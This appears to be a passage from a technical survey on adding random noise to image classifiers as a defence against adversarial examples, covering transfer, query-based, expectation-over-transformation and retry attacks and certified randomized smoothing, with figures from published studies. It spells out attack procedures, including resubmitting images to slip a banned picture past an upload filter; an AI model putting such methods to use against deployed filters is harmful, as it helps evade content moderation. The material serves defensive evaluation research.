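If an attacker creates the perturbation on a substitute model, any remaining accuracy is harder to attribute to the noise, because many such perturbations fail to transfer to the target model even without noise.

Zhou, Kantarcioglu and Xi (2018), in *Breaking Transferability of Adversarial Samples with Randomness*, show how large this effect can be. They trained pools of small CIFAR-10 networks that differed only in their random starting weights. The attacker had full access to one network and ran the Carlini–Wagner L2 attack on it, aiming for a chosen wrong label. The defender then classified the image with a network drawn at random from the pool. The attacked network misclassified all of these images, but with a pool of ten, the randomly drawn network got 82% right, against 85% on clean images. The test used no noise. If a study attacks one model,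 adds noise in front of another and reports 82% accuracy, that result is evidence about the noise only if the study also gives the second model's accuracy without it.

Zhou and colleagues did use Gaussian noise in a second defence, but added it to the network's weights instead of the image, with a standard deviation of 0.01. The two kinds of noise are related. Noise in the image moves the image relative to a fixed decision boundary, and noise in the weights moves the boundary relative to a fixed image. Either can undo an attack that has stopped just past the boundary. Weight noise cost less than one point of clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, and it worked only for as long as the attacker stopped early:

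| Attacker's confidence setting | Average size of perturbation | Accuracy, same network with noisy weights | Accuracy, random network from a pool of ten |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.0 | 70% | 82% |
| 5 | 1.5 | 9% | 79% |
| 10 | 2.1 | 0.2% | 73% |
| 20 | 3.5 | 7% | 59% |

The sizes are multiples of the perturbation size at a confidence setting of 0. A perturbation about 1.5 times that size defeated the weight noise almost completely, while the separately trained networks still resisted it. On MNIST, the accuracy of the network with noisy weights fell from 66% to zero at the first increase in the confidence setting.

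Zhou and colleagues had better results against PGD. At a budget of about 8 grey levels (0.03) on CIFAR-10, weight noise raised accuracy from 43.5% to 77.5%. However, the ten-step attack was weak, since an ordinary network still classified 43.5% of images correctly. The high accuracy is probably due more to that weakness than to the defence.

The best transfer attacks may also resist noise, even if the attacker does not intend it. *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2018) describes attacks that improve transfer by averaging the gradient over many noisy copies of the image, so that the perturbation follows the broad slope of the loss rather than details specific to one network. In a test with DenseNet-121 as the substitute and ResNet-34 as the target, Gaussian noise destroyed far fewer of these perturbations than of ordinary ones. The same was true of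 blur, rotation and JPEG compression, which the attacks had not been designed to withstand.

### Attackers who can only send queries

Some attackers have no substitute model and work only from the target's answers. In a score-based attack, these answers include a score for each class. To estimate the gradient, the attacker

1. sends the current image x and records the score f(x);
2. picks a random direction u, sends x + h·u for some small step h, and records the new score;
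3. divides the change in score by h to get the slope along u, and multiplies u by that slope;
4. repeats this for many random directions and averages the results.

The average points roughly along the gradient, so the attacker uses it to move the image and starts again. A defence that adds fresh noise to every query makes the comparison between the first two steps unreliable. Byun, Go and Kim (2021) give an example with a single input value in *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise*. The attacker wants to compare the model's output at 1.000 and 1.001. If the noise is 0.08 on the first query and −0.03 on the second, the model processes 1.080 and 0.971. The attacker still divides the difference in outputs by 0.001, although the two inputs are 0.109 apart and in reverse order.

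The size of the error is easy to work out if the model is close to linear over such short distances. Let g be the gradient of the score, and n₁ and n₂ the two draws of noise. The attacker measures

f(x + h·u + n₁) − f(x + n₂) ≈ h·(g·u) + g·(n₁ − n₂)

If the entries of u come from a standard normal distribution, the first term has a typical size of h·‖g‖ and the second of √2·σ·‖g‖. The error is therefore √2·σ/h times as large as the signal. With σ = 5.1 grey levels (0.02) and a step of h = 0.26 (0.001), it is 28 times as large.

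This ratio does not depend on the number of pixels. In the linear model of the previous section, a finished perturbation outweighs the noise by a factor of √d because all its pixel changes push the score the same way. A random probe lacks this advantage because it is no better aligned with the gradient than the noise is. Noise of a few grey levels, which would barely affect a finished attack, can therefore make the search for one fail.

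The attacker in this example needs about 800 times as many random directions (a factor of 1 + 2σ²/h²) to estimate the gradient as accurately as without the noise. In *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021) prove a result of similar form without assuming a linear model. Their upper bound on the number of queries grows with (σ/h + 0.71)². An upper bound doesn't show that an attacker needs that many queries, so the evidence that the defence works has to come from experiments.

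Other query attacks do not use the gradient. A local search proposes a change, keeps it if the score of the correct class falls, and discards it otherwise. Noise can reverse this comparison, so the attacker sometimes keeps changes that raise the score and discards ones that lower it. This happens more often when the change has a small effect on the score.

In a decision-based attack, the attacker sees only the predicted label. Many of these attacks use a binary search to find a point on the decision boundary, then test small random steps from there to estimate the boundary's orientation. Close to the boundary, even slight noise can flip the label. A flipped label is especially harmful to the binary search, because the attacker then discards the half of the interval that contains the boundary.

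### Larger steps and repeated queries

The noise can be weak enough to reduce accuracy on clean images only slightly. Byun and colleagues measured the accuracy of ResNet-50 on ImageNet as 76.1% without noise, 75.5% at σ = 2.6 (0.01) and 73.9% at σ = 5.1 (0.02). ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 was more sensitive, falling from 91.3% to 90.6% and 87.6% at the same noise levels. The researchers tested four score-based and four label-based attacks, and concluded that small noise neutralises most query attacks.

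Qin and colleagues argue that this overestimates the protection from small noise, because the attacker can take larger steps. When the step h and σ were both 2.6 grey levels (0.01), an attack called NES, which estimates gradients in the way described above, almost never failed on CIFAR-10. By the formula, this is because the attacker needs only three times as many directions when h equals σ. Steps that are too large weaken the attack, because the slope over a long distance is a poor guide to the slope at the image. On ImageNet, raising the step from 2.6 to 12.8 grey levels increased the failure rate of NES from 5% to 23%.

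The attacker can also send each query several times and average the answers, which applies expectation over transformation (EOT) to queries. Averaging M answers reduces the error by a factof √M, so an error 28 times the size of the signal takes about 800 repeats to reduce to the signal's size. Byun and colleagues object that this attack needs too many queries, and that the average still differs from the noise-free score because networks are not linear. In one of their examples, where the score is the sum of the squared pixel values, noise raises the average score by d·σ².

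The second objection is weak. In that example, the noise raises the average by the same amount for every image, so the increase cancels when the attacker subtracts one average from another. More generally, the attacker wants to fool the model with the noise in place, so the model's average score under noise is the right target.

The number of queries needed is a real obstacle, but mainly for attacks that estimate gradients. If the model is nearly linear, repeating a query in an old direction gives the attacker less information than querying a new one, which averages out the noise just as well. Qin and colleagues' results on ImageNet fit this. With σ = 5.1 and a fixed limit of 10,000 queries, the failure rate of NES was 78% when each query was repeated ten times and 76% without repeats. Allowing ten times as many queries lowered the failure rate only to 69%.

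Repeats helped much more with Square, a local search that changes square blocks of pixels. Its failure rate fell from 35% to 17% on ImageNet and from 30% to 12% on CIFAR-10, within the same limit of 10,000 queries. Successful attacks on ImageNet still took only 328 queries on average. A local search accepts or rejects each change based on one comparison, so it gains more from making that comparison reliable. However, ECO, another search attack, did slightly worse with repeats on both datasets.

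In their fairest test, Qin and colleagues used the best step size and number of repeats (one, five or ten) for each attack. SimBA had an L2 budget, and the other attacks had an L∞ budget of 12.8 grey levels (0.05). The noise had a σ of 5.1 grey levels. The table gives the share of attacks that did not succeed within the query limit, first without noise and then with it.

| Attack | Type | WideResNet-28, CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50, ImageNet |
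| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NES | gradient estimate | 1% → 5% | 0% → 25% |
| ZO-signSGD | gradient estimate | 6% → 14% | 24% → 33% |
| Bandit | gradient estimate | 3% → 48% | 2% → 54% |
| SignHunter | search | 3% → 23% | 3% → 31% |
| SimBA | search | 4% → 55% | 28% → 61% |
| ECO | search | 0% → 69% | 0% → 54% |
| Square | search | 2% → 12% | 0% → 10% |
| Accuracy on clean images | | 96.6% → 93.6% | 74.9% → 73.0% |

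Noise lowers clean accuracy by two or three points here and stops about half of the attacks in some rows. But attackers can choose their method, so the row where the defence is weakest matters most. The Square attack still succeeded on 90% of ImageNet images, and its successes took 82 queries on average, compared with 77 without noise. These figures may slightly overstate the attacker's success. If a test counts an attack as successful at the first wrong answer, a single random draw of noise can tip a borderline image into the wrong class, and the classifier might label the same image correctly on the next query.

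More noise helps if the model can tolerate it. Qin and colleagues briefly retrained both networks on noisy images, which let them raise σ to 12.8 (0.05) while losing about four points of clean accuracy in total. The Square attack's failure rate rose to 38% on CIFAR-10 but only to 15% on ImageNet. When they started from networks trained on attacked images, the same noise raised the failure rate from 50% to 73% on CIFAR-10 and from 16% to 39% on ImageNet. Clean accuracy on ImageNet was only 58% with these networks and this noise.

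### How fragile the attacks are

Noise that lowers a classifier's accuracy by a few points defeats most perturbations that an attacker has made as small as possible. These perturbations are fragile because the attacker stopped at the smallest change that worked, and making a larger one takes little extra effort. An attacker might also choose a larger perturbation for reasons unrelated to noise, such as better transfer to other models.

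Weak noise can keep a query attack from finding a perturbation by disrupting its search, but it gives little protection against a perturbation found another way, such as with a substitute model. An operator who relies on weak noise is therefore assuming that no attacker has a good substitute model or uses an attack like Square.

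## Image classifiers against attackers who plan for the noise

An attacker who has the model's weights and knows the defender's σ lacks only the noise values that the defender will draw for a particular image. The attacker therefore looks for a perturbation that works for most draws, which takes only a small change to PGD.

### Averaging the gradient over many draws

In a white-box attack, expectation over transformation (EOT) replaces the gradient in each step with an average over many random draws of the defence. Against single-draw noise, the attacker

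1. draws m sets of noise and adds each one to the current image;
2. computes the gradient of the loss on each of the m noisy copies;
3. averages the m gradients;
4. moves every pixel value by α in the direction given by the sign of the average, and pulls back any value that has left the budget;
5. repeats this from the new image with m fresh draws.

In the notation used for PGD, one step is

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign( (1/m) Σⱼ ∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ + nⱼ, y) ) )

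The attacker raises the average loss over all possible noise draws by averaging gradients, since the gradient of an average equals the average of the gradients. The added noise n doesn't prevent the attacker from computing these gradients, because changing a pixel of the image x by one grey level changes the same pixel of x + n by the same amount.

The gradient on one noisy copy equals the average gradient plus an error that depends on the noise drawn. These errors are independent and have mean zero by definition, so averaging m gradients reduces the error's standard deviation from s to s/√m, as with repeated queries. In a linear model the slope is the same everywhere, so s is zero and the noise doesn't affect the attacker's gradient, but in a real network the slope varies from copy to copy.

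Suppose it varies a lot, with s three times the average slope at every pixel. For normally distributed errors, the table gives the share of pixels the attacker moves in the right direction in one step, and the resulting shift in the model's score as a share of the shift a perfect gradient would achieve.

| Draws per step | Error, relative to one draw | Signs right | Share of the full shift |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
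| 1 | 1 | 63% | 26% |
| 10 | 0.32 | 85% | 71% |
| 100 | 0.10 | 99.96% | 99.9% |

Attackers get most of the benefit from the first few draws. When Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019) attacked several randomized networks in *Protecting Neural Networks with Hierarchical Random Switching*, they saw no significant gain beyond ten draws. Zhang and Liang found that more draws made their attack on Gaussian noise much stronger, but with diminishing returns, and they settled on 100 as the most that was practical.

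Even one noise draw per step can be enough if the attack has many steps, because the errors also average out across steps. If 63% of the signs are right, 50 steps of one grey level would move a typical pixel about 13 levels in the right direction, give or take 7. With 200 steps of a quarter of a level, it would move the same 13 levels, give or take 3.4. Both would reach the limit of a budget of 8 levels.

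### The attack on random resizing

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, used EOT in a study of nine defences from one machine-learning conference, all of which had seemed robust in white-box tests. They concluded that seven depended on gradients that were hard for an attacker to use. Their attacks defeated six of these seven completely and one partly.

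One of the six resized each image from 299 pixels across to a random size between 299 and 330, then placed it at a random position inside a 331-pixel frame of zeros. This gives 12,528 possible patterns of size and position. The designers' strongest attack optimised the perturbation against a small, fixed set of these patterns and left the Inception v3 classifier with 32.8% accuracy on images it had originally labelled correctly. The designers dismissed an attack over many more patterns as "computationally impossible" and said it might not converge.

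Athalye and colleagues ran that attack with EOT and a budget of 8 grey levels (0.031). Accuracy fell from 32.8% to 0.0%, and the classifier gave every image the wrong label that the attacker had randomly chosen for it. They counted an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong on all ten draws. They believed the designers' attack had overfitted to its fixed patterns.

An attacker doesn't need to try every pattern, so the designers' argument fails. The attacker can average over a sample, and the accuracy of that average depends on the number of draws and how much they vary, and hardly at all on the number of possible patterns. Similarly, a poll of a thousand people works about as well in a large country as in a small one. Gaussian noise therefore gains no advantage over random resizing merely from having vastly more possible patterns.

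The attack also needs little computation. Athalye and colleagues used 1,000 steps with 30 draws each, or 30,000 gradients per image. Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022), in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, repeated the attack with 200 steps and one draw per step, and it still succeeded every time. They also broke a random cropping defence on 99% of images without EOT by taking much smaller steps. They conclude that most randomized defences are not random enough to stop even ordinary PGD.

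Strong Gaussian noise is one of the defences against which PGD does better with EOT, which averages the gradient over several noise draws at each step. Gao and colleagues attacked ImageNet classifiers that other researchers had trained on noisy images. Each attack aimed for a particular wrong label, with a perturbation budget of 8 on the 0–255 pixel scale. At σ = 128 (0.5 on a 0–1 scale), PGD succeeded on 34.8% of images with 1,000 steps of one draw each, and on 40.3% with 100 steps of ten draws each. Both attacks used 1,000 gradients per image. At σ = 64 (0.25), PGD without EOT did well if it ran for enough steps.

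### Plain Gaussian noise under white-box attack

Zhang and Liang tested plain Gaussian noise on the image against a white-box attack and attacks computed on other models. None of the nine defences that Athalye and colleagues studied was of this kind.

The experiment used 1,000 ImageNet photographs from a 2017 competition on adversarial attacks. The organisers had removed pictures that good classifiers often get wrong, so the undefended network, InceptionResNet-V2, labelled 99.3% of the 1,000 correctly. The white-box attack, PGD with ten steps and 100 draws per step, targeted the complete defence. The noise had σ = 32. The table gives accuracy under attack.

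| Defence | ε = 1 | ε = 2 | ε = 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 16.0% | 6.0% | 2.3% |
| JPEG compression | 22.4% | 9.9% | 4.5% |
| Random resizing and padding | 30.7% | 9.8% | 2.3% |
| Gaussian noise | 57.3% | 29.9% | 11.4% |
| Gaussian noise, then five colours | 56.0% | 46.0% | 29.4% |

In the last row, the defence adds the same noise and then replaces each pixel with the nearest of five colours picked from the image. Zhang and Liang proposed this defence and used plain noise as a comparison.

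Plain noise raises accuracy by 41 points at a budget of one grey level, but by only 9 points at a budget of four. To push accuracy down to 16%, the attacker needs a budget of a little over three grey levels with noise, compared with one without it. That is a real obstacle, but a change of three or four grey levels is still hard to see.

The experiment's main weakness is that the attack ran for only ten steps. The attacker computed 1,000 gradients per image, but used them to make each step more precise rather than to take more steps. Athalye and colleagues ran between 100 and 10,000 steps, as many as each attack needed to converge. A longer attack would probably lower the accuracy in every row, including the undefended one, so 57.3% is best read as an upper limit on the accuracy the noise preserves at ε = 1.

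Zhang and Liang also varied σ from 0 to 64 at a budget of one grey level, recomputing the attack each time. As the noise increased, accuracy under attack rose from a very low level and accuracy on clean images fell. With each defence at its best σ, a closely related version of the five-colour filter, which blends the colours instead of picking one, scored 7.4 points higher than plain noise. The filter's advantage was therefore not simply due to a poor choice of σ for plain noise.

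For the transfer test, Zhang and Liang used the three best attacks from the competition with a budget of 8. They changed the defended network to one trained on attacked images, and lowered σ to 16 because they expected these attacks to be weaker.

| Defence | Best attack | Second | Third | Mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gaussian noise | 69.1% | 66.3% | 69.1% | 68.2% |
| Fewer grey levels per colour | 61.2% | 61.3% | 69.9% | 64.0% |
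| JPEG compression | 65.0% | 51.0% | 21.3% | 45.8% |
| Winning defence in the competition | 87.3% | 44.1% | 33.8% | 55.1% |

Noise did better on average than the competition's winner and was far more consistent. However, Zhang and Liang did not report how the new network did against these attacks without preprocessing, so much of the 68.2% may come from the network's own training and the poor transfer of some attacks. Rounding the pixel values, which involves no randomness, came within about four points of that figure.

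This test also lacks a clean accuracy figure for plain noise. When noise at σ = 16 was followed by a filter that reduces the image to ten colours, clean accuracy fell from 97.1% for the network alone to 92.7% with the version of the filter that blends colours and 88.6% with the version that picks one.

On MNIST, a network defended with plain noise at σ = 38 (0.15) also did better under white-box attack than the undefended network, most clearly at budgets of about 18 and 25 grey levels. But Zhang and Liang's randomized defences made a network trained on attacked digits less robust. They suggest that this network was already well adapted to digits without noise.

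Wang and colleagues found no such protection at a larger budget with weaker noise. They added Gaussian noise before every convolutional layer of a CIFAR-10 network, during both training and use, with σ = 5.1 (0.02) at the input and half that at later layers. The noise lowered clean accuracy by about one point. PGD with 100 steps and a budget of 8 made the network give the attacker's chosen label on every image.

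Wang and colleagues' attack worked about as well when they switched the noise off while computing the perturbation as when they used EOT. The noise was too weak to disrupt a perturbation that pushed the image well past the decision boundary, as with the high-confidence attacks in the previous section. An attacker can therefore defeat weak noise without estimating anything about it.

### Training the model to tolerate the noise

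Gao and colleagues argue that adding more noise and retraining the model to handle it undermines the defence. They call a model invariant to the noise if adding noise never changes the model's label for any image. Such a model gives an attacked image the same label with or without noise, so the defence has no effect. The closer training brings a model to invariance, the less the noise can change its labels for either clean or attacked images.

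They illustrate the argument with a model in which an image is a single number. One class clusters around −1 and the other around +1, both with a standard deviation of 1, and the classifier uses the number's sign to choose the class. The attacker can move the number by up to 1. The defence adds a random number with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, which shifts the inputs as well as scattering them. Retraining moves the classifier's boundary from 0 to 1 to compensate for the shift.

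| Version | Clean accuracy | Of those, still right under attack | Right under attack, out of all images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No noise | 84.1% | 59.4% | 50% |
| Noise, old boundary | 71.1% | 70.4% | 50% |
| Noise, new boundary | 76.0% | 65.8% | 50% |
| New boundary, vote over many draws | 84.1% | 59.4% | 50% |

Gao and colleagues define robustness as in the third column. By that measure, noise improves robustness, retraining removes part of the improvement, and a majority vote removes the rest. They prove that robustness and invariance always move in opposite directions in this setting.

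The last column, which follows from their formulas, shows that at this budget the share of all images that the classifier gets right under attack never changes. The apparent gain comes entirely from dividing by fewer images, because the noise has already made the classifier fail on the others.

The example is an imperfect model of the plain defence because ordinary Gaussian noise has mean zero. It causes no shift, so retraining would have nothing to correct in this one-dimensional setting. The case against noise training therefore depends more on experiments with real networks.

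In an appendix, Gao and colleagues attacked CIFAR-10 networks before and after training on noisy images. Each network classified an image by majority vote over 500 noisy copies. The attack targeted one fixed wrong label, using 100 steps, 20 draws per step and a budget of 8.

| σ | Clean accuracy, before → after training | Attack success, before → after training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 31 (0.12) | 23.4% → 83.6% | 52.1% → 63.1% |
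| 64 (0.25) | 14.7% → 77.9% | 1.1% → 29.5% |
| 128 (0.5) | 12.3% → 71.1% | 0.0% → 18.1% |
| 255 (1.0) | 10.1% → 56.7% | 0.0% → 12.3% |

At every noise level, attacks succeeded more often after training, as expected from the argument. But the lower success rates before training hardly count as protection, because a network that is close to guessing is difficult to steer towards any particular label. Stopping all attacks is no use when accuracy is 10.1%, since guessing among ten classes gives 10%.

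The post-training results are more favourable to noise than Gao and colleagues conclude. As σ rises, attack success falls from 63% to 12%, while clean accuracy falls by 27 points. Training removed some of the resistance to attack but left much of it. These success rates are for targeted attacks, so they understate how often an attacker could cause an error, since any wrong label is easier to produce than a chosen one.

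Single-draw noise is appealing because it works with an existing model, but such a model may tolerate only weak noise, which a long attack can overcome. Stronger noise requires retraining, and any remaining resistance may then come more from the retrained model than from the random draw.

### Attackers who try again

Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) point out in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* that if a defender draws fresh noise for every query, an attacker can resubmit the same image in the hope that the attack succeeds under a different draw. Only randomized defences have this weakness. The attacker needs no gradients, only the label the model returns.

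If the classifier labels an image correctly with probability p on each try, it does so N times in a row with probability pᴺ. Suppose an attacked image fools the classifier in only 5% of draws. The chance of at least one success is then

1 − 0.95ᴺ

which is 40% after ten tries and passes 90% after 45. A test that submits each image once would report 95% accuracy on such images.

Lucas and colleagues compared noise redrawn for each prediction with one noise pattern reused for every prediction. On a single try the two are equally accurate on average, since the fixed pattern is itself a random draw. On repeated tries the fixed version gives the same answer, while the random version can only get worse. On ordinary CIFAR-10 test images, with up to 100 noisy copies per prediction, the random version was less robust in every case, although voting over more copies made its answers more stable.

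How much this matters depends on the application. Someone trying to get a banned picture past an upload filter needs to succeed only once, and failed attempts may carry no penalty. A defender could limit the number of submissions or block repeated ones, though an attacker could get round an exact-match check by changing one pixel by one grey level.

Fixing the noise pattern stops the retries but lets a white-box attacker optimise against that exact pattern. Lucas and colleagues found that this gave the attacker no measurable advantage under PGD when the classifier voted over about five or more noisy copies. They conclude that such a vote is robust because it combines several predictions near the image, not because the noise is secret.

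The evidence is less clear for defences that use one noisy copy of the image. Lucas and colleagues tested a defence that adds noise and then removes it with a diffusion model. Fixing the noise reduced accuracy under attack from 88% to 67%, but alternating between two patterns brought it back to 83%. Unpredictable noise therefore seems to help somewhat in such defences, although just two patterns provide most of the benefit.

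Retries also affect how evaluators should count successful attacks. If the classifier labels an attacked image correctly in 60% of draws, a majority vote over many draws gets it right, but a single draw gets it wrong 40% of the time. An attacker with five tries succeeds at least once 92% of the time. *Stochastic Security* (2020) argues that a fair test must use enough draws to approximate the averaged classifier before declaring an attack successful, and that the usual 10 to 30 may be too few. That standard suits a defence that averages its predictions. Single-draw noise should instead be judged by the error rate per draw and the number of tries the attacker gets.

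### What survives an adaptive attack

One argument for noise is that an adaptive attack is harder than a fixed one even when it succeeds. Sharad and colleagues measured the extra effort on 100 ImageNet photographs with random target labels. Against a defence without randomness, the attack took fewer than 20 steps to raise the target label's average probability to 0.8. With one draw of uniform noise of up to 25.5 grey levels (0.1 of the full range), it took about 35 steps to reach a probability of 0.6, and doubling the noise raised this to about 100 steps.

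The attack also needed larger perturbations when noise was added. Without randomness, it reached high confidence with a normalised L2 distance below 0.02. The distance rose above 0.025 with the weaker noise and above 0.035 with the stronger. Sharad and colleagues found that the attacks defeated all the randomised defences they tested, but suggested that noise might still help against an attacker who has little time or can make only very small changes.

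The extra time is a poor reason to rely on noise. Athalye and colleagues argue that a defence is no more robust if an attack takes ten seconds instead of one, and a hundred steps is a modest computation for anyone who already has the model. The larger perturbation is a better reason, because it limits the attacker however much computing power is available. Zhang and Liang found an even bigger increase in perturbation size. But in both experiments the attacker could still succeed on many images with a faint change.

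*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses (2020)* reports breaking a series of published defences and similarly concludes that randomness rarely helps a defence that has no principled reason to include it. Gao and colleagues see two principled uses for random preprocessing. It can hinder an attacker who knows little about the defence and can send only a few queries, and it can support a mathematical guarantee.

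That guarantee covers a vote over many noisy copies, not a single noisy copy, and it holds even if the attacker knows everything about the method. However, the noise must be random. Lucas and colleagues note that a defender who fixes the noise pattern and reveals it to the attacker loses the guarantee, even if known attacks do no better than before.

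## Averaging over many noisy copies, and the guarantee it gives a classifier

Randomized smoothing classifies an image by majority vote over many noisy copies of it. Cao and Gong used a similar vote over 1,000 random points, but had no proof that it was safe. With Gaussian noise, it can be proved that if a large enough share of the copies get the same label, no perturbation shorter than a certain L2 length, called the certified radius, can change the result of the vote.

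### From differential privacy to a certified radius

The first guarantee of this kind for ImageNet-sized networks came from differential privacy, a theory about publishing statistics on a database without exposing any single record. A differentially private computation adds enough randomness that changing one record barely changes the probability of any output. Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, treated an image as the database and its pixels as the records. Let A be a model with noise added, and let x and x′ be two images within the permitted distance of each other. The privacy condition is that for every set S of outputs,

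P(A(x) in S) ≤ e^β · P(A(x′) in S) + γ

More noise allows smaller values of β and γ. The condition also limits how far a perturbation can move the average score of each label. The top label is therefore safe if

top average score > e^(2β) · (runner-up's average score) + (1 + e^β) · γ

This guarantee is valid but very cautious. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved a much stronger one. Call the ordinary model the base classifier. Let pA be the probability that it gives a noisy copy of x the most common label, and pB the probability of the second most common label. The vote then returns the same label for every x + δ whose perturbation δ has an L2 norm below

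R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, turns a probability into a number of standard deviations.

Suppose σ is 64 grey levels (0.25), 90% of noisy copies get the top label, and the other 10% all get the same wrong label. Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28, so the radius R is 0.125 × 2.56 = 0.32 on the 0–1 scale, or 82 grey levels. For the same vote, Zhang and Liang's bound gives a radius of 0.20 and Lecuyer and colleagues' bound gives about 0.10.

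### Why the guarantee holds

The defender knows only that the base classifier gives label A to at least a share pA of the noisy copies of x, so the proof uses the worst classifier that meets this condition. When the attacker moves the image by δ, the whole cloud of noisy copies also moves by δ. To do as badly as possible on the new cloud while still labelling a share pA of the old one correctly, the classifier should make its errors at the points that are much more likely in the new cloud than in the old. These are the points furthest along the direction of δ, so the worst classifier has a flat boundary perpendicular to δ, at a distance of σ·Φ⁻¹(pA) from x.

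After a perturbation of length r towards that boundary, the share of copies that still get label A is

Φ( Φ⁻¹(pA) − r/σ )

In the example, the top label's worst-case share is 68% at r = 0.2 and falls to half at r = 0.32. With more than two labels, the same argument limits the runner-up's share to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pB) + r/σ). R is the perturbation length at which these two bounds meet, and any real classifier does at least as well as this worst case.

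A defender who knows only pA and pB cannot guarantee a larger radius, because a classifier with a flat decision boundary can have those same probabilities and fail just beyond R. A particular network may be much more robust than its certificate guarantees. Cohen and colleagues constructed a classifier whose vote is the same for every input, even though the theorem certifies a radius close to zero at one point.

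They also proved that if the base classifier is linear with two labels, the vote returns the same label as the base classifier without noise, and R equals the distance to the boundary, as in Ford and colleagues' formula. In that case, adding noise only measures the robustness the base classifier already has. For a curved boundary, the vote can differ from the base classifier and be more robust.

The certificate applies to whichever image the model receives, clean or attacked. If the vote on an incoming image has a radius of 0.32 and an attacker has moved that image by less than that, the vote on the original would have given the same label. The label may still be wrong, since the theorem guarantees only that it doesn't change.

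### How small the radius is

An attack that changes every value of a 224-by-224 colour image by 4 grey levels has an L2 length of about 6.1 (4/255 × √150,528), 19 times the radius in the example. A perturbation with the example's length of 0.32, spread evenly over the image, changes each value by a fifth of a grey level. To certify a radius of 6.1 at σ = 64, the base classifier would have to misclassify fewer than one in about 10¹³⁰ noisy copies.

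The guarantee covers larger changes per pixel when fewer pixels are changed. Cohen and colleagues note that a radius of 1.0 covers a change of 255 grey levels to one pixel, 25 to each of a hundred pixels, or 8 to each of a thousand.

### Estimating the vote

Nobody can compute pA exactly for a neural network, so the defender estimates it by sampling. To classify an image, Cohen and colleagues' procedure

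1. runs the base classifier on n noisy copies;
2. counts the votes for the two most common labels;
3. tests whether the split between them could plausibly have come from tossing a fair coin;
4. returns the top label if the test rules this out, and otherwise abstains.

The test keeps the chance of returning a label other than the true majority at or below α, set at 0.1%. If all the votes in a sample of 100 go to two labels, the test returns the winner only if it has at least 67 votes.

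On ImageNet with σ = 64, the procedure abstained on 12% of images when it used 100 copies, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. Accuracy was 65% with 100 copies and 69% with 10,000, so most of the abstentions with 100 copies were on images that the 10,000-copy vote got wrong. A vote over 100 copies took 0.15 seconds.

An attacker can also make the procedure abstain more often. A perturbation slightly shorter than R may leave the top label with just over half the votes, and the procedure will then usually abstain. The guarantee rules out a wrong answer, but a system that must give an answer for every image needs a fallback for abstentions.

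Finding the certified radius takes many more copies. The procedure guesses the top label from 100 copies, then runs 100,000 fresh ones and counts how many get that label. From this count it computes a lower confidence bound, a value that the true pA exceeds with 99.9% confidence. It assumes that all remaining votes could go to a single rival, so pB is at most 1 − pA and the formula simplifies to

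R = σ · Φ⁻¹(lower bound on pA)

The procedure abstains if the bound is one half or less. For the same share of votes, more copies certify a larger radius. At σ = 64, 90 votes out of 100 certify a radius of only about 0.19, while 90,000 out of 100,000 certify almost the full 0.32.

*Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) points out that the simplified formula certifies nothing when pA is at most one half, even if the runner-up is far behind. With shares of 45% and 20%, the full formula still gives a radius of 0.09 at σ = 64. Cohen and colleagues chose the simplified formula because they found that the remaining votes usually go to one runner-up.

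Certifying one ImageNet image took Cohen and colleagues 110 seconds with a ResNet-50. At that rate, certifying the 50,000 images of the ImageNet validation set takes over 1,500 GPU-hours, as *RRISE* (2026) notes. An operator does not have to certify every incoming image, because computing the radius does not change how robust the vote is. But even a vote over 100 copies takes a hundred times as much computation as single-draw noise.

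### More noise, larger radius, lower accuracy

Certified accuracy at radius r is the share of test images that the vote labels correctly with a certified radius of at least r. Cohen and colleagues measured it on 500 ImageNet images and trained a separate ResNet-50 for each noise level. Radii are on the 0–1 scale.

| σ | Clean accuracy | r = 0.5 | r = 1.0 | r = 1.5 | r = 2.0 | r = 3.0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
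| 64 (0.25) | 67% | 49% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 128 (0.5) | 57% | 46% | 37% | 29% | 0% | 0% |
| 255 (1.0) | 44% | 38% | 33% | 26% | 19% | 12% |

An ordinary ResNet-50 labels about 76% of ImageNet images correctly, so the weakest noise here lowers accuracy by about nine percentage points and the strongest by about 32. But the strongest noise also allows some images to be certified at a radius of 3.0, equivalent to changing each pixel value by 2 grey levels if the change is spread evenly.

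The zeros are partly due to the limited number of samples. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, the lower bound on pA is only 0.99993, which gives a radius of 3.8σ, or 0.95 for the first row and 1.9 for the second. More copies would increase this maximum radius, but very slowly.

Raising σ also stops helping at some point. *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (2020) shows that strong noise shrinks the regions that the vote assigns to some classes and can make them vanish. In its experiments, the average certified radius rose until σ was somewhere between 128 and 255 grey levels (0.5 and 1.0), then fell.

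### Making the base classifier handle noise

The theorem makes no assumptions about the base classifier, but the radius is useful only if the classifier labels noisy images correctly. Ordinary classifiers don't at these noise levels. Cohen and colleagues explain that in high dimensions clean images and their noisy copies hardly overlap, so the noisy copies are unlike anything in the training data of a network trained on clean photographs. In *Denoised Smoothing*, Salman, Sun and colleagues (2020) applied the vote to an ordinary ResNet-50 on ImageNet and obtained 12% clean accuracy and 4% certified accuracy at radius 0.5.

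To solve this problem, Cohen and colleagues followed Lecuyer and colleagues in adding fresh Gaussian noise to the training images. They got the best results when the training noise had the same σ as the voting noise, and too little training noise seemed to do more harm than too much.

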